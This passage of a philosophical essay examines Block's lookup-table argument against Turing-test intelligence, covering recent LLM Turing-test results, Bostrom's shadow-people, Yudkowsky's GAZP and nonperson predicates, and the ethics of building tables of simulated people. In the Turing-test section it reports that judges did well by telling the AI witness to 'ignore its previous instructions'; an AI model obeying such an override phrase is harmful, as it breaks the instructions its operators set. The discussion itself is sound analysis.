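| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without one | 21% | – |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if judges did no better than guessing, which would lead them to choose the machine half the time. All three models that played a character passed. Judges did much worse than guessing with GPT-4.5, picking it over the real person in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention.

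In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a similar test in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for a model because it has seen much less Finnish text. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for playing a Finn. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the person correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, about as long as Block's imaginary test, although judges asked only five questions on average. Judges were especially likely to err when they relied on style, for example by taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. With so few games, it is possible that such judges could still be right about two times in three over a longer series. Segersven and Henttonen also mention that other versions of the test have produced different results.

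A machine that passes the Turing test therefore now exists, at least for conversations of this length, but it is too small to be Block's lookup table. By Shieber's method, a complete table with 3.6 × 10¹² bits of storage could cover only about the first 42 characters, or eight words, that the judge typed. Conversations in the fifteen-minute games typically contained 22 messages.

The transcripts alone would be much weaker evidence. In 61 per cent of the five-minute games the judge made small talk, which stored phrases can largely handle, and only 12 per cent included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but Block's machine would have stored suitable replies to those messages too.

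The results also support Block's suspicion that passing the test is a poor measure of what produced the answers. ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, and some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI system wouldn't be so rude. GPT-4.5 won most of its games only when it was given a character to play, although its parameters were the same either way. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human being, which depends only partly on intelligence.

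Segersven and Henttonen think Block's objection, which they group with Searle's, underestimates how much competence fluent conversation requires. But Block's argument doesn't depend on underestimating that competence, since he stipulated that his machine has all of it.

### What a network inherits from its table

Hoel is right that any language model with fixed parameters is input-output equivalent to some lookup table. This doesn't make the model a table, any more than Nanda and colleagues' network is a list of 12,769 sums. The inheritance argument fails for networks for the same reason it failed for compressed tables.

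Block denied that the table was intelligent because its processing was elementary and its programmers had thought of every reply. Both reasons apply when a model recites a newspaper article. The journalist thought of the sentences, and the model deserves no more credit for them than Jones does for the grandmasters' moves. Neither reason applies when a network combines intermediate results to work out an answer that was not in its training data. Nobody gave the network that adds modulo 113 the sums missing from its training data, or the idea of using circles.

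Showing that a network isn't a lookup table removes one reason to deny that it is intelligent, but doesn't show that it is. Nobody thinks the adding network understands numbers, any more than a pocket calculator does. The case that a language model has the rich processing Block required is much stronger than the case for his table. How strong it is depends on what researchers find inside such models, and so far they have analysed few abilities as thoroughly as modular addition.

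Some critics think they already know enough about the mechanism to reject the claim, because a language model only predicts the next token or only reproduces statistical patterns in its training text. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the "etiological strategy", because it replaces an explanation in terms of beliefs or reasoning with a different account of what caused the model's behaviour. They argue that it isn't decisive, and the adding network helps to show why. The description "trained to predict the answer" was true of that network both when it was memorising and after it had learnt to add, so we can't tell from what the training rewarded which method the network ended up with.

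More detailed knowledge of a mechanism can debunk a specific claim. If researchers trace a clever answer to a stored copy of somebody else's, the answer is no longer evidence that the model reasoned. If they find that a model ignores the name in the question about the ark, its answer "Two" is no longer evidence that it knows the story. But each such discovery concerns only one answer or one type of question. To conclude that a model has no beliefs at all, a critic also needs a theory on which the model's kind of processing can't constitute beliefs.

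Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. They think our ordinary practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and knowledge gives us a reason to apply these terms to language models, though further evidence could overturn it. They limit this claim to mental states we can understand in "metaphysically undemanding terms", and advise more caution about conscious experience.

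The evidence about storage and computation supports that division. For a functionalist, finding states in a network that combine to produce its behaviour would be direct evidence about whether it has beliefs. It would be evidence about experience only if experience also depended on how a system processes information. Block doubts that it does, and supporters of integrated information theory deny it.

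## Could tables supply simulated people without minds?

If something without experiences can talk like a person, designers might use it to simulate people without causing suffering. A historian could simulate a town in a plague year, with thousands of inhabitants who act terrified but feel no terror. A player could bully a character in a game without hurting anyone. A mindless simulated person is one that behaves like a person but has no mind, and a lookup table seems an obvious way to make one.

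### Bostrom's shadow-people

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations like ours survive long enough to acquire enormous computing power, almost none of those that do want to simulate their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. He assumed that a computer would produce experiences if it copied the workings of a brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. He did not need to assume that everything that behaves like a person has experiences.

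Bostrom estimates that simulating one brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The brains take up most of the computing power, because a simulator can simulate the surroundings in less detail. It could leave out the inside of the Earth, for example, and work out what an electron microscope shows only when somebody looks through one.

A simulator could also save computation by fully simulating only one person or a small group. Bostrom calls everyone else in such a simulation "shadow-people", simulated just well enough that the complete people notice nothing suspicious. He is unsure how much computation this would save, and whether anything could behave exactly like a real person without conscious experience. He also thinks nobody should expect to be the only real person in a simulation unless such simulations are extremely common. A simulation of all human history would contain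 about 100 billion minds, so there would have to be about 100 billion one-person simulations for each full-history simulation before most simulated people lived in one-person simulations.

Bostrom mentions that advanced civilisations might ban simulations of their ancestors because the people in them would suffer, although he doubts that creating a human race is clearly wrong. Populating a simulation mostly with shadow-people, simulated people without minds, would seem to answer this objection, since most of the apparent victims of a simulated plague would feel nothing.

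If Block is right, convincing behaviour without a mind is at least logically possible, which eases one of Bostrom's doubts. But Block's machine makes the other doubt much worse, because a table would need far more storage than a brain. Bostrom estimates that human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits a second. A shadow-person with senses that fine could receive 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different inputs in its first second, and the table would need a row for each. A table covering only about the first four millionths of a second would exceed even the larger estimate of what the universe can store, 10¹²⁰ bits.

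A designer could shrink the table by giving the characters coarser senses and less to respond to. But somebody or something would still have to fill in the replies, and that work might create the suffering the designer hoped to avoid.

### Tracing the talk to its source

Philosophers who describe Block's machine seldom say much about where its table came from. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the table's origin the main issue in a 2008 blog post, *GAZP vs. GLUT*. GLUT stands for "giant lookup table", and GAZP for Yudkowsky's "Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle". In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. A table is physically nothing like a person, so it isn't a zombie in this sense, but like a zombie it seems to talk about an inner life it doesn't have.

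Yudkowsky points out that a table that matches a person's replies is extremely improbable. Almost every possible table contains gibberish, so something must explain why this one doesn't. When he traces the explanation back, he generally finds a conscious being. He compares the table to a mobile phone, which can produce a lecture on consciousness because a lecturer is speaking at the other end.

This principle implies that the words have a conscious source, but not that anybody felt what they describe. A novelist who writes a deathbed scene is conscious but needn't be dying. For a designer who wants to avoid suffering, it therefore matters a good deal whether the replies come from an author's imagination or from a working model of the character.

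### Authors and actors

Block's programmers write the table by imagining what Aunt Bertha would say. A programmer who writes her complaint about a headache probably doesn't have a headache. The programmers may be bored or feel sorry for her, but these are ordinary feelings for people who have agreed to do a job. If a table is short enough for people to write, having them write it is the most promising way to make a character that cannot suffer.

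McDermott imagines a series of actors who work further and further ahead of the judge until they have recorded the whole table, and the work grows quickly at each step. An actor who answers the judge live has to think of one reply to each remark. To have a recording ready before the judge types anything, about 10³⁶⁷ actors must each prepare for a different remark, and only one of their recordings will be used. Staying two turns ahead takes about 10⁷³⁴ actors, and staying three ahead takes about 10¹¹⁰¹. Faster actors could each record several replies, but somebody would still have to think of every reply.

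McDermott cites the philosopher Richard Purtill, who argued in 1971 that a judge faced with stored answers is comparing two sets of human answers, one of which arrives through a computer. On this view, the actors' work creates no additional mind in the table, which is what the designer of a painless world wants. But the table does not reduce the number of minds involved if each character needs 10³⁶⁷ actors before it can answer a single remark.

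Block also allowed authors to work from a theory of Aunt Bertha instead of their imaginations. If they had a complete theory of her neurons and calculated each step with pencil and paper, they would in effect be running a model of her brain. Anyone who thinks a computer running this model would feel her headache needs a reason to deny that the paper calculation would produce the same feeling. A difference in material or speed might be such a reason, but the fact that people are doing the arithmetic doesn't seem to be.

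### Running a model of the person

The most direct way to fill in a table without having people write the entries is to run a model of the character on every possible conversation and record the replies. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky writes that doing this with a model of a human brain would create "uncounted googols" of people (a googol is 10¹⁰⁰). Some would be in extreme pain, and most would have gone mad, because what they sensed would have no connection to what they did.

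He imagines a table for a whole body, covering every possible sequence of sensations. A table for typed conversation would be less horrifying to make, but still unpleasant. Nearly all the possible remarks are strings of unrelated words, so nearly every copy of Aunt Bertha would spend her hour with a judge who made no sense. The table would also need her reply to every possible wording of every threat and of the news that her husband had died. The model would have to react to that news to produce her reply, even if no judge ever typed it.

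All this matters only if the model has experiences. Biological theories of consciousness imply that it doesn't, and integrated information theory implies the same for a model on an ordinary computer. But a complete table is a poor way to avoid suffering in either case. If running the model creates no experience, the designer doesn't need a table and can let visitors talk to the model directly. If it does, making the table creates vastly more experience than one live conversation would.

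### Unrolling does the same work

Mechanical unrolling might seem to avoid this problem, because it turns a program into a table by applying fixed rules. McDermott calls the process "perfectly mindless". He needed such a process because he had ruled out any table made by sentient beings acting out all the conversations.

But McDermott's proof still needs the model. Each branch of the unrolled program contains an instruction to react to a particular remark using everything Aunt Bertha knows at that point. The unrolling carries out this instruction in advance, computing what she would type, how long she would take, and what she would then know, since her next reactions depend on it. The proof therefore replaces the many actors with many runs of the model, whose states McDermott himself assumes correspond to what Aunt Bertha believes and intends.

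McDermott could answer that only the rules are mindless, just as a computer processor's rules are mindless even if the program it runs is intelligent. That describes the rules fairly, and he never claims that the model feels anything, because he sets felt experience aside throughout his paper. But if the model does feel something, his method fills in the table in the way he prohibited, with sentient beings enacting every conversation.

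Unrolling saves some work because conversations that begin the same way share their opening steps. The toy agent with one memory slot has four possible two-turn conversations. Running each from the beginning takes eight reactions, while unrolling takes six. For an interview of fifty exchanges, unrolling cuts the work by a factor of roughly fifty, which hardly matters when the tree has 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes.

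A cleverer compiler might avoid running the model by finding a shortcut to Aunt Bertha's replies that doesn't pass through any of her mental states, just as a formula can give a sum without the separate additions. But a program that used the shortcut could converse exactly as she does, so the designer would have to find out whether that program had a mind. If it didn't, the designer could use it to simulate Aunt Bertha and wouldn't need a table.

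In a footnote, McDermott asks, without answering, whether it is ethical to create a model of a person, run it for an hour to take a test, reset it, run it a few more times and then "junk it". Unrolling raises the same question on a much larger scale, because it makes a new version of the model's knowledge for each branch and discards that version when the branch runs out of time.

### Tables that nobody made

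A table formed by accident would need neither the authors nor the model. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims to have generated one at random with a quantum device. If the philosopher generated many tables and picked the one that matched a person, the match is due to whatever did the picking, which Yudkowsky thinks is probably conscious.

It would be hard to pick the right table without bringing back the original problem. To tell whether a reply in the middle of a random table suits Aunt Bertha, someone has to imagine or calculate what she might say there, and do the same for every row. Making every possible table doesn't help, since the designer still has to find the right one before a visitor can use it.

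The philosopher can insist that the right table came out of the bin by pure luck. Yudkowsky first replies that the improbability now comes from the philosopher, who specified the lucky result. But he also thinks that if someone really did draw such a table by chance, it wouldn't be conscious, because consciousness must involve more than inputs and outputs. He therefore agrees with Block that the right replies are not enough.

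An accidental table would be an ideal mindless simulated person if Yudkowsky is right, but a designer can't rely on accidents. With 95 characters to choose from, the chance of typing a particular hundred-character reply at random is about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁹⁷. The designer also couldn't fully check a table, since, as McDermott notes, nobody could ever inspect more than a minute part of a full-sized one. An object guaranteed to hold only a table might really contain a hive of tiny people pretending to be Aunt Bertha.

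### Reading out a finished row

Suppose the table exists, and whatever happened during its construction is over. When a visitor types a remark, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the reply stored there. Most theories of consciousness give no reason to think that this step adds an experience, because it involves no broadcasting, no feedback and no state that plays the role of a pain.

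The question is harder if the table stores complete mental states instead of replies. In a 2008 mailing-list post, *Re: Mathematical Model of GLUTs and Lookups*, Lee Corbin described a table that uses a system's current state only to look up the next one. His example is Conway's Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. An ordinary program applies the rules to each pattern to work out the next. Corbin's table already contains all the patterns and goes from one to the next. If the patterns were successive states of a simulated brain, the table would go through the same states as the brain in the same order.

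Corbin held that the table would not be conscious, even though from the outside it would look like a conscious computation. He had given up strict functionalism years earlier, partly because it seemed to undermine ordinary moral concern about other people's suffering. Functionalists can agree with him about the table without giving up functionalism. They can say that a mental state must help to *produce* the next one, and that a state which serves only as an address doesn't do so in the required way. Someone who thinks only the order of the states matters can't say this, and has to accept that each reading of the table repeats the experience.

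If reading the table adds no experience, Yudkowsky's comparison with a phone is misleading in one respect. When a voice on the phone cries out in pain, somebody is in pain now, and the listener can call a doctor. A finished table is more like a recording. If anyone suffered, it was while the table was being made, and a visitor can't relieve that suffering or add to it. Kind and cruel remarks lead to different rows, but the model has already reacted to both. The moral decision is therefore whether to make the table. Bullying Aunt Bertha afterwards couldn't hurt her, though it might be bad for the visitor's own habits.

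### Conversations with a menu

The table becomes manageable if visitors choose from a few fixed responses instead of typing whatever they like. Suppose a game offers the same four responses at every turn: agree, disagree, ask why, or change the subject. There are four possible conversations after the first choice, sixteen after the second, and so on. A table for eight turns needs 4 + 4² + … + 4⁸ = 87,380 replies.

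The table below shows what longer conversations would require. It assumes that each reply has a hundred characters and takes an author one minute to write, and that an author works 2,000 hours a year. The last column assumes that a model of a person fills in the replies instead. It gives the number of visits at which live conversations would have required as many reactions from the model as filling in the table did.

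| Turns | Stored replies | Storage | One author's time | Visits to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87,380 | 9 megabytes | 9 months | 10,923 |
| 12 | 22 million | 2 gigabytes | 186 years | 1.9 million |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 147 terabytes | 12 million years | 73 billion |

One author could write the eight-turn table in less than a year, and it would take up less space than a few photographs. A studio with two hundred authors could write the twelve-turn table in a similar time. The twenty-turn table would take up 147 terabytes, which fits on a modest rack of disks, but no group of authors could write that many replies. A program would have to produce them, and the designer would need to know whether the program had experiences. If it remixed things that people had written, then by Yudkowsky's principle its talk of feelings would trace back to those people. Yudkowsky says of a chatbot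 of this sort that such talk doesn't mean the program itself is conscious.

The last column shows when a table made by a person-model might be worth having. The model has to react 87,380 times to fill in the eight-turn table, but only eight times to talk to one visitor. If the model feels something each time it reacts, making the table creates more experience than live conversations would until nearly eleven thousand people have used it. Further visits add no experience. A popular game might have that many visitors in a day. The twenty-turn table would reach that point only after about nine visits from everybody alive.

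The kind of reactions matters as well as the number, because the table covers every path. Even if most visitors were kind to the character, the model would still have to go through every conversation in which the visitor disagreed eight times in a row.

### Where the design breaks down

A lookup table can handle visitors who choose from a menu only because the menu rules out most of what they might say. If they can type freely, the table almost immediately becomes too large to build, as it did for Block's machine.

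Even when visitors choose their lines from a menu, the table becomes unmanageably large if they talk to a character over many days. If a visitor talks to a character for eight turns a day, a week's conversation has 56 turns, and the table needs about 7 × 10³³ replies. The designer could restart the same eight-turn table each morning, but then the character would greet the visitor as a stranger on the second day. Adding a few registers to store the visitor's name and whether they have quarrelled would help a good deal. It would also begin to turn the table into a program that works out its replies, and the more the character had to remember, the further that change would have to go.

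Visitors can also compare notes, which would expose a character that always gives the same replies. McDermott says that if judges in a Turing test may confer, one can treat them as a single "jury" and their interviews as one long interview. If three people each talk to a character for eight turns, one after another, and the character has to remember all of it, its table must cover 24 turns and needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ replies. Three separate tables would need only 262,140 replies in total, but the character could not tell the third visitor what the first had said.

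All these difficulties would apply to shadow-people at once. The complete people in Bostrom's smaller simulations would live among them for decades, say whatever they liked to them, and talk about them with one another. Only the most marginal characters, such as a stranger who gives directions and is never seen again, could come from a table of reasonable size.

A table could store only the rows that somebody reaches, just as Bostrom's simulator fills in the view through an electron microscope only when somebody looks. An author or a model would then have to work out what the character says whenever a visitor reaches a new row, so that visitor would be talking to the author or the model. The stored rows are useful only if a later visitor follows the same path, which happens often with a menu but hardly ever in free conversation, where two people's remarks soon differ.

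A deterministic simulation is the one exception. A simulator could run it once with complete people, record everything one of them does, and run it again with the recording in that person's place. Everyone else would behave exactly as before, so the recorded behaviour would always fit theirs. The person would not experience the same life again in the second run, but would already have lived it in the first.

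### Certifying that a program is not a person

A designer who wants to avoid creating suffering needs a way to tell which programs are safe to run. *Nonperson Predicates* (Yudkowsky, 2008) raised this problem for a different sort of simulation. If a powerful AI system tries to predict the people around it, its most accurate model of a human being might be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. Astronomers, similarly, eventually predicted the planets accurately by calculating the motion of a simplified version of each one, moment by moment. The AI system might consider trillions of such models of people as hypotheses and delete each one when its predictions failed.

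Yudkowsky proposes a test he calls a nonperson predicate. It returns 1 for every program that is a person and may return either 1 or 0 for any other program. A 0 therefore guarantees that the program is not a person, but a program that gets a 1 may or may not be one. One can combine several such tests, since a 0 from any of them is enough to show that the program is not a person.

The test only has to identify some things that certainly aren't persons, so it requires less than a complete theory of consciousness. A test that always returned 1 would meet the definition but be useless. A useful test must rule out personhood for some programs that predict or imitate people well. Yudkowsky admits that he has no nontrivial test.

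Yudkowsky says nobody knows whether using abstractions and probabilities instead of a detailed brain keeps a model of a person from being conscious, however convenient that would be. He also asks whether a human mind is the simplest kind that can be sentient. If it isn't, a size limit alone would not be a safe test, because a small program might still have experiences.

The eight-turn table is a strong candidate for a 0 because its processing is so simple. It contains only 87,380 pieces of text, and its program just follows the branch for the visitor's choice and prints what it finds. An inspector could read the program in a few minutes and check that nothing else was running. The small size of the file would not justify a 0 by itself, since nine megabytes could also hold a much more elaborate program.

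A supporter of integrated information theory might still want to examine the hardware, in case somebody had built the table around a grid of logic gates with a high Φ. McDermott might object that if the table came from unrolling Aunt Bertha, it inherited her mental states for eight turns. But an author could write the same 87,380 replies by hand and produce an identical file, which McDermott would regard as a recording of the author. It is hard to believe that only one of two identical files has a mind when both run on the same computer in the same way. The certificate would cover only the finished table, so a designer who used a model to fill it in would need to clear the model separately.

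Butnaru, in a comment on the website LessWrong, points out that evaluating a program with a nonperson predicate must not itself commit the wrong the predicate is meant to prevent. Unrolling a program to check whether it is equivalent to a harmless table could commit that wrong, because if the program is a person, the unrolling runs that person through every branch before anyone can inspect the result.

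Proving that a program has an equivalent table, without unrolling the program into one, isn't enough to clear it. Hoel's argument that deployed language models aren't conscious relies on equivalences of this sort, but a person can have an equivalent table too, at least over a limited time. A test that cleared everything with an equivalent table would therefore clear people, which a nonperson predicate must never do.

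The blog post *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* compares Pythia 12b, a fairly small language model that takes up about 40 gigabytes, with an equivalent lookup table, which would take up 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. In a comment below the post, a writer who appears to be Hoel replies that scientists shouldn't have to build a machine before it can count against a theory. If someone could define a machine that would refute general relativity, he says, the theory couldn't be defended on the grounds that the machine was too big to build.

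That may be a good reply about how to test theories, but a certificate concerns the program that will actually run. If the 40-gigabyte program could suffer, the fact that an imaginary table with the same replies would feel nothing wouldn't change that. No program that converses freely on a real computer can be a complete table, so an inspector has to examine how the program works out its replies.
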